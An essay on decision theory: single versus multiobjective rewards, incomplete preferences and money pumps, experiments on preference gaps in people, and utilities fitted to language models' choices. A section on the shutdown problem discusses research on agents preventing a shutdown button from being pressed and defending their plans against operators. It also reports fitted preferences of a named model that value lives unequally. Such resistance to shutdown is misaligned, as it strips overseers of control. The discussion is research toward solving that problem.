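An agent that forgets part of its history can still follow an optimal policy if and only if, for every group of equally long histories it can't tell apart, at least one action is best after all of them. For example, a doctor who forgets whether her patient has had an X-ray can't act optimally if the best next step depends on it.

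### Whether a single reward is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximizing a single reward could account for all the abilities we associate with intelligence. To avoid hunger, for example, a squirrel must learn to recognize nuts, store them and remember where they are. The researchers also thought that one number could represent many kinds of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

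Peter Vamplew and colleagues disagreed. In *Human-Aligned Artificial Intelligence Is a Multiobjective Problem* (2018), they proposed giving an agent a vector of values, one per objective, and letting it choose actions by a non-linear rule, meaning one that doesn't just add up weighted values. In *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), they defended this view against Silver and colleagues, arguing that a single reward can't account for some aspects of intelligence and creates unacceptable risks of unsafe behaviour.

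Consider a cleaning robot with three settings:

| | Rooms cleaned | Chance of breaking nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.90 |
| Normal | 6 | 0.98 |
| Slow | 3 | 1.00 |

Under a non-linear rule, the robot might clean as many rooms as it can while keeping the chance of breaking nothing at 0.97 or higher. It then chooses the normal setting. It would make the same choice if it scored each setting by adding 100 times this chance to the number of rooms, which gives scores of 100, 104 and 103. But suppose an upgrade lets the fast setting clean 20 rooms with the same risk. The fast setting's score rises to 110, so a robot using the weighted sum switches to it, while one using the threshold keeps the normal setting. The designer could prevent the switch with a larger weight, but only if she anticipated the upgrade.

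A defender of single rewards can reply that one number still describes the robot's final choice. We can give the chosen setting a 1 and the others a 0, as we did with the doctor's treatments. A more useful function takes both columns and gives a lower score to any setting below the threshold. Many researchers who use vector rewards accept this. Rodriguez-Soto (2026) explains in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that most of their methods assume a utility function combines the objectives into one number. Many programs learn a set of candidate policies first, so that the user can specify the utility function later.

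This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the robot needs only one reward. To apply the function, the robot must know both the number of rooms and the risk. If the owner moves the vases and lowers the threshold to 0.90, a robot that has kept both columns can switch to the fast setting immediately, but one that has kept only a 1 and two 0s would have to learn again. The function also scores a whole policy, and it may be impossible to split that score into rewards for each step.

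### Utility functions that no policy maximizes

Scoring whole policies raises problems that don't arise with an ordinary sum of rewards, such as whether to apply the utility function before or after averaging over possible outcomes. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, which is worth 1 to either of them, and a hospital measures utility by the benefit to whichever patient benefits less. If a coin toss decides who gets the kidney, each patient has an expected benefit of 0.5, so applying the utility function to the expected benefits gives 0.5. But one patient gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, so applying the function to each outcome and then averaging gives 0.

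Rodriguez-Soto suggests using the first method when long-run averages matter, as for a commuter who takes the same trip every day. The second method suits a patient who will have only one treatment. The two methods always agree if the utility function is a weighted sum.

Another problem is that there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent chooses an action worth (1, 0) with probability p and otherwise one worth (0, 1), so its expected totals are x = p and y = 1 − p. Its utility is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero. For any positive p, the utility is 2 − p/2, so a smaller positive p is always better. But at p = 0 the agent loses the bonus and its utility drops to 1. Rodriguez-Soto proves that a best policy exists in a finite problem if the utility function is continuous and applies to expected totals.

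Even a continuous utility function can make an agent abandon its own plan. In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the utility of (x, y) is x² + y². The agent first receives (1, 0) whatever it does, and then chooses between (0, 6) and (4, 4). The possible totals are (1, 6) and (5, 4), with utilities of 37 and 41, so it plans to take (4, 4). If it considers only the remaining reward at the second step, the utilities are 36 and 32, so it takes (0, 6) instead. An agent that remembered its first reward and added it to the total would keep to its plan.

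For a utility function applied to expected totals, Rodriguez-Soto proves that at least one policy is optimal in every state if the function is strictly increasing in a weighted sum of those totals. This guarantee is of little use to Vamplew and colleagues. Such a function ranks policies in the same order as the weighted sum, so a designer could use a single reward function instead.

When the utility function is applied to each possible total before averaging, the guarantee fails even with a single objective. Suppose an agent first receives 10, and then chooses between 19 for certain and an even chance of 30 or 10. The certain option gives a total of 29, and the gamble gives 40 or 20. If totals of 20, 29 and 40 have utilities of 200, 290 and 400, the gamble is better at the start, with an expected utility of 300 against 290. If the same function gives 10, 19 and 30 utilities of 10, 181 and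 300, an agent that ignores the first reward will prefer the certain 19 at the second step, because it then compares a utility of 181 with an expected utility of 155 for the gamble.

Some preferences have no utility function at all, but an agent may not need one that matches all of them. Rodriguez-Soto calls a utility function *quasi-representative* if it has the same set of maximal policies as the preferences. It can rank the other policies differently. Take the doctor who puts survival before comfort, and suppose she has these treatments:

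| | Chance of survival | Comfort | 20 × survival + comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0 | 18 |
| Second | 0.8 | 1 | 17 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0 | 16 |

If she can also choose among the treatments at random, with any probabilities, no utility function matches her whole ranking, for the same reason as before. Yet the first treatment, which she prefers to every other treatment and every random mixture, also has the highest score in the last column. The scores put some of the other options in the wrong order. For example, a 10% chance of the first treatment and a 90% chance of the third gives an 81% chance of survival, so she prefers this mixture to the second treatment, but its score of 16.2 is lower than the second treatment's. As with Pitis's fixed discount factor, these errors matter only to an agent that doesn't find the best policy.

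## Whether rationality requires every pair of options to be comparable

Being able to rank all its options makes planning easier for an agent, and some philosophers think rationality requires it. They argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can end up paying for something it already had. Others reply that some options can't be compared, and that an agent can leave them unranked and still avoid such losses.

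### Two careers and a pay rise

Suppose a graduate can become an accountant or a cellist. She has thought hard about both careers, and neither seems better. Then the accounting firm raises its offer by $500 a year. The new offer is better than the old one, but it still doesn't seem better than playing the cello. If the two careers had been equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other, so the pay rise would have made accounting the better choice. So they were not equally good. This is the *small-improvement argument* that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. It relies on the small bonus that Savage used to test for indifference.

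The doubtful step is the claim that the rise doesn't settle her choice. The claim has some support, since she would presumably have found the choice just as hard if the firm had offered the higher salary from the start. But this is evidence only of how the options seem to her, which philosophers have explained in at least four ways.

Joseph Raz took such options to be incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, agrees that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks they are still comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, *parity*. Her "chaining argument" starts from a clear case. A cellist who plays badly and can hardly pay the rent has a worse career than the accountant, so those two careers are comparable. We then improve the cellist's career in tiny steps until it is the one the graduate is considering. If no tiny step can turn comparable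 careers into incomparable ones, the final pair must be comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the ancient paradox in which adding one grain of sand never turns a few grains into a heap. "Comparable" may be vague in the same way as "heap", although Chang argues that the hard cases are not just borderline cases of a vague word.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while Chang distinguishes them. This dispute makes little difference for utility functions, because on either view neither career is at least as good as the other, so no single number per career can represent how they compare.

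John Broome thinks the comparison is vague. There may be no fact about whether the cello is better, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. The cello is clearly better if accounting pays little enough, and accounting is clearly better if it pays enough. If the careers were incomparable at the salaries in between, it would be false there that either was better. But the top of this range seems blurred, with some salaries at which it would be false that the cello is better but not quite false that accounting is. Broome holds that accounting must then be better at those salaries, which would make the edge sharp. Since the edge seems blurred, he concludes that the range contains vagueness and no incomparability. Other philosophers have offered counterexamples to the principle he uses to infer that accounting must be better.

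Even if a true ranking exists and the graduate doesn't know it, her ignorance alone doesn't explain why $500 makes no difference. Suppose she gave each possible ranking a probability and averaged the values. If the two careers had unequal averages, she would already have a preference, and if the averages were equal, the pay rise would give her one. To stay undecided both before and after the rise, she must be unable to settle on the probabilities or on how much is at stake, which is a different problem from not knowing the true ranking.

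Only this last view fits a single utility function. If the comparison is vague, a set of functions fits better, with one for each acceptable way of weighing money against music. But even if nothing makes one career better, the graduate might have a practical reason to adopt a ranking if she would be worse off without one.

### Paying a dollar for your own egg

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to or taken from either one. Suppose she owns the egg and a trader offers her the album for it. She doesn't think the egg is better, so she may agree. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. She doesn't think keeping the album and the dollar is better than getting the egg back, so she may agree again. She now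 has the egg she started with and one dollar less. Philosophers call such a scheme a *money pump*, and Chang suggested one of this form in 1997.

Someone indifferent between the egg and the album would avoid the loss, because she would prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar and refuse to trade back. Someone with cyclic preferences who judged each trade on its own would prefer every trade in the cycle and keep paying. The owner of the egg could take the loss without violating her preferences, but she could also refuse to trade back, leaving the trader with the egg.

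Thornley suggests that a decision-maker can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has traded the egg for the album, she won't trade the album for the egg minus a dollar.

The policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own choices. Suppose it did. She would have turned down some option A and later faced a choice between B and C. The policy would rule out B for being worse than A, leaving C, even though C was worse than B. By transitivity, C would be worse than A too. She would then have foreseen that turning down A could only lead to something worse, and she would have kept A.

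An agent that avoids losses can still miss a gain. Someone who trades only for things she strictly prefers will refuse the album, even if she knows that the trader will next offer the egg plus a dollar for it. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposed a rule that avoids both mistakes. Among the plans that are still open and acceptable, the agent rejects any that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. After the first trade, "buy the egg back for a dollar" looks acceptable compared with "keep the album", but it was worse than "never trade", so she rejects it.

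Petersen adapted this rule from Bradley's strong maximality and proved that an agent who follows it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The agent's preferences can be incomplete and even intransitive, provided they meet Bradley's condition on cycles. The proofs cover agents that replan at each step and agents that reason backwards from the last choice. They also cover choices under uncertainty, but for agents that replan, the probability of an event must not depend on what they plan to do after it.

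### Whether past options should count

The rule can treat two people differently even when they have the same preferences and options. Each has the album and can swap it and a dollar for the egg, but the rule forbids the swap only for the one who used to own the egg. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, regards the lost chance to keep the egg as a sunk cost, which shouldn't affect what is rational now. On this view, the mistake was giving up the egg, because that could lead to something worse than the egg but nothing better.

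Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent avoids any such first step, even if she is certain she would choose well later. This caution protects her from the simple pump but exposes her to a longer one. She has the egg and knows that the trader will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, minus $1 | Offer 2 |
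| 2 | Egg, minus $2 | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Album, minus $1 | Egg |

She can't rank the egg against the album, with or without these payments. She reasons backwards:

- At offer 4, she might choose either outcome.
- At offer 3, declining might therefore leave her with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, and couldn't bring her anything better than the album. She would accept.
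- At offer 2, she would be choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, so she might do either.
- At offer 1, declining might leave her with the egg minus $2 and, given her later choices, couldn't bring her anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. She pays the dollar.

She has paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept for nothing by declining every offer. The trader could make her pay a large sum by adding more rounds. Gustafsson doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet such a trader. He considers preferences irrational if they would force a sure loss in some possible situation, even if the person who has them never faces it.

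The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends heavily on the cautious rule. The owner could plan to decline every offer, and at no point would she prefer to do anything else. Gustafsson answers that by offer 4 her plan gives her no reason to keep the egg, since taking the album minus a dollar would be just as reasonable. That may be right, but if she is certain that she will keep the egg, it is hard to see why she should pay a dollar to avoid a choice that only she will make. The cautious rule makes more sense for someone who doesn't trust herself to follow a plan.

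Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required people to stick to their plans unless they preferred not to. He sees nothing irrational in abandoning a plan for an option that is no worse than what the plan now offers. But even if rationality merely permits people to stick to their plans, someone who only wants to avoid losses can do so by sticking to hers.

### Whether the policy fills the gaps

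Another objection is that the policy works by completing her preferences in stages. From now on, she will always keep the album rather than take the egg minus a dollar, which in practice looks much like preferring the album. Gustafsson makes the related point that if agents have to revise their preferences to fit their plans in order to escape a money pump, that counts against their original preferences.

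Petersen replies that following a plan is different from preferring its outcome. In one of his examples, a mule is both hungry and thirsty and can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. It arbitrarily picks the hay and sets off. We can then predict that it will eat, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay to water, because it could equally well have picked the water.

He also proved limits on how far a version of his rule can fill the gaps when the agent discovers choices it hadn't known about. If these choices include no new outcomes, the rule fills no gaps. If they do, it may fill some, but others always remain. Suppose the options are eggs and albums with various sums of money, and the owner can rank eggs against eggs and albums against albums, but never an egg against an album. However many choices she faces, she remains free to pick either the best egg or the best album. The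 proof assumes that the options divide neatly into groups like these and that the extra choices involve no chance events.

In a reply to Petersen's post, one reader argued that the rule merely completes the agent's preferences at the start, because the agent picks a plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. This seems correct for a single run of choices, since some complete ranking will always fit what the agent does. But if we run the same agent again, the gap in its preferences reappears. It may choose the album this time, and adding a dollar to the egg still won't settle its choice next time. So whether the gap remains depends on whether we care about what the agent might have done or only about what it does.

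### Pizza and the committee

A committee whose members all have a veto also behaves like an agent with incomplete preferences. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that such a committee can avoid exploitation without a utility function, and gave financial markets as an example. He suggested modelling some agents as committees of "subagents", each with its own utility function. This amounts to a multi-utility representation in which each function belongs to a subagent.

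Four years later, Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argued against this idea. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. These are some of their utilities:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. This matches the career example, in which the graduate preferred one accounting job to the other but couldn't rank the cello against either.

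Suppose that on half of their evenings John and David have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John vetoes the anchovy and David vetoes the pepperoni, so David's average utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they sign a contract that gives up both vetoes, they will have anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. This in effect exchanges mushroom for pepperoni, and it raises David's average to 2.5 and John's to 2.

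If the pepperoni offer came on 80% of evenings, this contract would lower David's average from 2.6 to 2.2. But David and John could draw lots so that David gives up his veto only a quarter of the time. David's average would then rise to 2.8, and John's from 1.2 to 1.4. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent has a reason to keep making such commitments as long as its preferences contain this pattern. Once the pattern is gone, any options the agent still can't rank fall into groups that it can treat as ties, so a utility function can represent its preferences.

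This argument is good for two people who would otherwise use their vetoes, but weaker for a single agent that has both utility functions and can plan ahead. Accepting both offers gives a higher average on each function, so such an agent already prefers that plan. It can carry the plan out without acting against any preference, because anchovy isn't worse than mushroom. It needs no contract, and it can leave anchovy unranked when other choices come up.

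Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their pizza eaters are oddly inconsistent, since they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that the argument might still apply when a designer, evolution or a training process shapes a short-sighted agent. But the designer would need to know which offers are likely. Suppose a short-sighted agent takes an egg with probability p and otherwise an album. Half the time, an agent that took the album can swap it for an egg plus a dollar, and half the time, an agent that took the egg can swap it for an album plus a dollar. The agent misses the chance to get what it took plus a dollar with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is, so making it always take the egg wouldn't help.

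### Theorems and assumptions

Thornley examined the "coherence theorems" that AI safety researchers have often cited as proof that any agent will suffer avoidable losses unless it acts as if it maximized expected utility, and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems derive expected utility from axioms that include completeness, and aren't about losses. Dutch book arguments, which are about sets of losing bets, restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

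The remaining arguments for completeness are money-pump arguments, which depend on debatable assumptions such as Gustafsson's cautious rule. Completeness matters more here than the other axioms because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it. If his case for completeness fails, those arguments don't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a coherence theorem. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), a short introduction to the von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems, points out that these theorems qualify if the term loosely covers any result connecting rationality axioms with expected utility. This looser definition doesn't affect Thornley's main point, which is that a theorem that assumes complete preferences can't show that an agent must have them.

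### The case for filling the gaps

Defenders of completeness can argue for it without a theorem, starting from the fact that an agent always does something. In a forum discussion titled *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, one contributor argued that where a model of an agent contains no preferences, the agent will still behave in some way, and that others can exploit this behaviour unless it implies an ordering. The same contributor thought completeness matters only for choices that might actually arise. Nobody has to choose between a world where peach ice cream is the only food and one where Shakespeare never existed, and nobody can make money from a person's failure to rank them.

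Completeness also doesn't require anyone to have thought about every pair. Gustafsson compares preferences to a calculator, which can work out any sum when asked without having stored the answer. On this view, someone who hasn't yet compared two holidays may still have complete preferences. She has a gap in her preferences only if, once she compared the two, she would rank neither holiday at least as high as the other.

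Complete preferences are also easier to use. An agent that maximizes a utility function over final outcomes can forget every offer it has turned down and still never pay for something it could have kept. An agent with incomplete preferences has to remember its plan or its past options to avoid this. It can usually fill the gaps without reversing any existing preference, so it might as well do that and no longer need to remember them.

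Gambles create a further difficulty. Suppose a fair coin has decided which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which the album. You can have the left box, or the right box plus a dollar. However the coin landed, you would be choosing between an egg and an album, one with an extra dollar, and you can't rank those, so it seems acceptable not to prefer the right box. But both boxes give you an even chance of the egg or the album, and the right one comes with an extra dollar either way, so it seems clearly better.

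*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that you should judge the boxes by their chances of each outcome and so prefer the right one. Averaging with a set of utility functions gives the same answer, because the extra dollar raises the right box's average utility under every function in the set. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore handle this case, but it has to give up a reasonable-looking principle that would never cause a conflict if its preferences were complete.

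Together these points make a strong practical case for complete preferences, at least in an agent that acts only for itself. But they give the graduate no basis for deciding which career to put first. If she completed her ranking by tossing a coin, it would mislead anyone who used it to find out what she valued.

### Leaving gaps in AI systems on purpose

Developers who train chatbots on people's choices between answers rely on rankings in this way, but they usually don't let a person say that she can't compare two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that if she has to choose anyway, the system that learns from her choices will treat her as irrational. If she sees the same pair twice, she may pick a different answer each time, and the system will count the reversal as an error.

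Mistaking incomparability for error can affect whether a system lets a person supervise it. Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a robot can act immediately, do nothing, or let a human decide whether to allow its action or switch it off. They prove that the robot will always leave the decision to a fully rational human. If the human makes errors, the robot will defer to her only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants. A robot that mistakes her inability to compare two options for an error therefore has less reason to defer to her. Letting people leave pairs of answers unranked would remove this source of apparent errors.

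Other researchers want the system itself to have gaps in its preferences. In the *shutdown problem*, a designer wants an agent that does its job well, shuts down when someone presses a button, and neither prevents nor causes the pressing. Thornley has proved that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and that agents capable enough to be useful will often prefer either that the button be pressed or that it stay unpressed. He proposed giving the agent preferential gaps instead.

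Indifference would not be enough. An agent that is indifferent between completing 100 tasks with the button pressed and 100 with it unpressed will prefer 101 tasks with the button unpressed to 100 with it pressed, so it may interfere with the button for the sake of one task. An agent with a gap in its preferences can lack a preference in both cases, as the graduate did before and after the pay rise. The reader who thought Petersen's rule completes the agent's preferences at the start saw a danger that an agent that begins by picking a plan in which the button stays unpressed may go on to defend that plan against its operators. The gap would then make the agent's first choice arbitrary without making the agent any safer afterwards.

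Benavoli and colleagues solve the shutdown problem differently, by giving up continuity. In their model, obeying a shutdown instruction has absolute priority over the task, so no amount of success at the task can justify ignoring the instruction. What the agent should prefer depends on whether a person has told it to shut down. These lexicographic preferences can be complete, so this solution doesn't require any options to be incomparable. But an agent with these preferences, like the doctor who put survival first, should sacrifice its whole task for the slightest reduction in its chance of disobeying.

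Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give a more general reason for leaving some pairs of options unranked. They argue that people's values may be incommensurable, so a utility function can misrepresent even one person's values. Reward functions may still suit narrow tasks, where people are willing to weigh their values against each other. For broader uses, they propose systems that meet standards for a particular role, such as that of a good assistant.

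Such a system's preferences could be coherent within each task without any single utility function representing them all. It might rank drafts of a letter and routes to the airport without ranking any draft against any route, much as the doctor can rank treatments for each form of an illness separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely partly on Thornley and Petersen for the claim that rationality permits such gaps. Their proposal also limits the harm the gaps could do, because a system with narrow tasks rarely has to trade something in one task for something in another. A general-purpose assistant with a single budget of time and money would constantly have to make such trades.

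## Experiments on whether people and language models rank every pair

Experiments might show whether people have gaps in their preferences, though whether rationality permits such gaps is a philosophical question. The gaps are hard to detect because most experiments make people choose. Someone who can't rank two gambles still has to pick one, and Danan (2005) explained in *Dissertation Abstract* that a person with complete preferences could have picked the same one.

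Asking people to make the same choice again helps only a little in testing whether they rank every pair. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision repeatedly, and that researchers often count this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. But someone who changes her answer may also have made a mistake, changed her mind or been indifferent from the start. Indifference was common in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), where 138 people could pick more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximizing a utility function, and they typically treated more than three pairs of goods as equally good.

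Experimenters have therefore looked for behaviour that indifference can't explain. They have let people pay to postpone a choice, decide by coin flip even after one option improves, or answer "I don't know".

### Paying to postpone

Suppose you can choose between $10 for certain and an even chance of $5 or $18. You can commit to one today or wait a week to choose. Committing today adds a few cents to your prize. If you were indifferent, you would commit and take the extra money, so if you postpone, you aren't indifferent.

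Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used a design of this kind and concluded that people's preferences were significantly incomplete. Danan reports that they were about as incomplete for safer lotteries as for riskier ones.

However, people with complete preferences may also pay to wait. They might expect to learn next week whether they need the cash for rent, or they might like to keep their options open. The experiment reveals incompleteness only if we assume that people postpone because they can't rank the options.

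Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tried the same idea with real goods. They showed people every possible menu of two or more headsets from a set of five. Some people had to choose from each menu, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now". Everyone then made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and a quarter of them won the headset they chose. Winners who had answered "I'm not choosing now" for that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second.

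Of the 154 people who could defer, 35% did so at least once, and those who did deferred at nearly half of the menus. In the first experiment, participants could try on the headsets before their final choice, so they may have deferred to learn more about them. In the second, participants learned nothing new and still deferred about as often. The researchers also excluded from the first experiment 58 people who deferred when only one headset was on offer. Those people can't have deferred because they struggled to compare headsets, so some of the other deferrals may have had different causes too.

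Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found that 71% of the people who could defer made perfectly consistent choices, compared with 57% of the 128 who had to choose. Part of this difference arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the share of simulated random choosers who would have looked consistent on the same menus. After this correction, the figures were 61% and 57%, so most of the gap disappeared.

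A questionnaire on indecisiveness gives better evidence that forcing a choice causes some of the inconsistency. When people had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third were perfectly consistent, but only 47% of the least decisive third. When they could defer, the figures were 72% and 78%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Leaving it to a coin

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered people bets on two urns, each holding 100 balls that were either red or black. A bet paid €15 if the ball drawn was the colour the person had bet on. Nobody in the room knew how many balls in urn B were red. Everyone was told how many were red in urn A, and this number changed over 21 rows of choices. For someone who bet on red, the chance of winning with urn A fell from 100% to 0% in steps of 5 percentage points. In each row, people could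 choose urn A, urn B or "I am indifferent", which let a fair random device choose for them.

Someone who thinks urn B has 40 red balls is indifferent only when urn A also has 40. She should choose A when it has 45 and B when A has 35, so she should use the random device at most once. But someone who can only say that urn B has between 33 and 47 red balls can't rank the urns when A has 35, 40 or 45, so she might use the device three times.

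Cettolin and Riedl dropped 20 of their 55 participants for choices such as turning down a guaranteed win. Of the other 35, 48% used the device at least twice. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because when the researchers replaced urn B with a guaranteed €7.50 for a new group, 90% used the device at most once. For a third group, they raised urn B's prize to €20. The person with the range of 33 to 47 should then have trouble choosing when urn A has 45, 50, 55 or 60 red balls, and people did use the device when urn A offered higher chances of winning than before.

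Indifference doesn't easily explain these results, but a preference for randomizing might. If you don't trust an urn whose contents you don't know, tossing a coin to choose between the two urns can seem safer than betting on either one. Your preferences would then be complete, with the coin toss ranked first.

A person who ranks the coin toss first should be willing to pay a little for it. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, used this to study the people who had repeatedly chosen the coin toss. About half of them never paid for it, as if their preferences were incomplete. About a third behaved as if they liked to randomize, and the rest fitted both descriptions. So perhaps a quarter of all participants had gaps in their preferences that a taste for randomizing can't explain.

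Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a stricter test in *Difficult Decisions*. People bet on which of two shapes is larger. Everyone wants to back the larger shape, so only their beliefs about which one is larger can be unclear. For each bet, they state the chance of winning at which a lottery for the same prize would be just as attractive, and they may give a range. If the computer then draws a lottery whose chance of winning falls inside that range, a coin flip determines whether they get the lottery or the bet.

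Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for "left is larger" and the same range for "right is larger". A taste for hedging can't explain this, for the following reason:

1. When the lottery has a 54% chance of winning, she prefers to toss a coin between it and the bet on the left shape. She does the same with the bet on the right shape.
2. If her preferences are complete, she considers each of these coin tosses at least as good as the lottery alone.
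3. Someone who likes to hedge should then consider an even mixture of the two coin tosses at least as good as the lottery too.
4. That mixture gives her the lottery half the time and a randomly chosen bet the other half. Whichever shape is larger, her chance of winning is 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 50% = 52%.

She would therefore have to consider a 52% chance of the prize at least as good as a 54% chance. It's more plausible that she couldn't rank the options.

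Many of the choices in this experiment fitted ordinary expected utility. The rest often didn't fit even very general models of complete preferences that allow for hedging. Many people gave such answers in only some rounds, which suggests that incompleteness depends on the comparison as well as the person. People also tended to take longer when they gave a range.

### Saying "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people to compare gambles whose payoffs depended on whether an online dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word wasn't a verb and $2 if it was. People could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

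The researchers estimated each person's preferences from their rankings, leaving out the "don't know" answers. To give people a reason to answer carefully, they then paid some of them with the gamble that the estimate suggested they would prefer in a question they had never seen. Halevy and colleagues object that telling the truth isn't always the most profitable way to answer, and that a person who would most like a coin toss can't ask for one.

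Thirty-nine percent of the participants said "I don't know" at least once, but participants gave that answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. The most undecided person gave it in 17 out of 50. So if we assumed that everyone could rank all of these gambles, we'd be wrong about two in five people but only a few of the pairs.

People seem to have understood the difference between "the same" and "I don't know". When a gamble appeared next to itself, 93% said the two were the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. In the other comparisons, people tended to call gambles the same when the payoffs were similar and to say they didn't know when the payoffs differed more.

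People apparently said "I don't know" because they had trouble deciding how much risk they wanted to take. Uncertainty about the dictionary wasn't the main cause. Of the people who were sure of their estimate of the chance of a verb, 36% said "I don't know" at least once, against 43% of those who were unsure. In a new group that was told the exact chance, 37% did.

For another group of 200 people, the researchers hid some payoffs or wrote them as convoluted formulas, and 76% said "I don't know" at least once. This shows that people will use that answer when they need it. But filling in the missing numbers would have resolved many of those cases, and it wouldn't help a graduate who can't choose between accounting and the cello.

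The same 639 people also compared the gambles without the last two answers. In 14% of the cases where they reported a strict preference with all four answers, they chose the other gamble when they had only two. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals may reveal gaps in their preferences that people weren't aware of. If we count the reversals, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. In support, Nielsen and Rigotti point out that reversals were most common in the comparisons where other people most often said "I don't know", with correlations of about 0.8.

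The 98% figure is probably much too high. When one gamble paid more than another whatever the word turned out to be, people ranked it higher only 89% of the time. Anyone who prefers more money should rank that gamble higher, so the other 11% were presumably mostly mistakes. A similar error rate in the other comparisons could account for many of the reversals, and with 50 comparisons each, almost everyone would reverse at least one by mistake.

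### Fitting utilities to a language model's answers

A language model will answer far more of these questions than a person would put up with. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, instructing them to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times in the other, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

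Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them, chosen to be informative. They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted probability that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the first should win 84% of the time. With variances of 2, it should win 69% of the time. The outcome with the higher mean is always the favourite, so if the fit is good, the model's choices are close to a single ranking.

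The fit improved steadily with the size of the language model, and larger models' preferences also contained fewer cycles. Choosing at random for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1% of them.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. A linear formula applied to a large model's internal activations predicted its choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The newest models in the study date from 2024.

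This is good evidence that a single number per outcome summarizes the answers of large models well, but weaker evidence that the models have values. A program that always chose the alphabetically first outcome would have no cycles and would fit a utility function perfectly. It would do badly on the lotteries, though, so the lottery results and the open questions are more informative than the fit.

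The fitted numbers also imply comparisons that look alarming. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly. They calculated the exchange rate by fitting a curve, in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, to many separate choices between different numbers of lives saved in different countries. The rate is therefore a prediction about how the model would trade, and we should check it against actual trades before relying on it.

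### When the model always answers "A"

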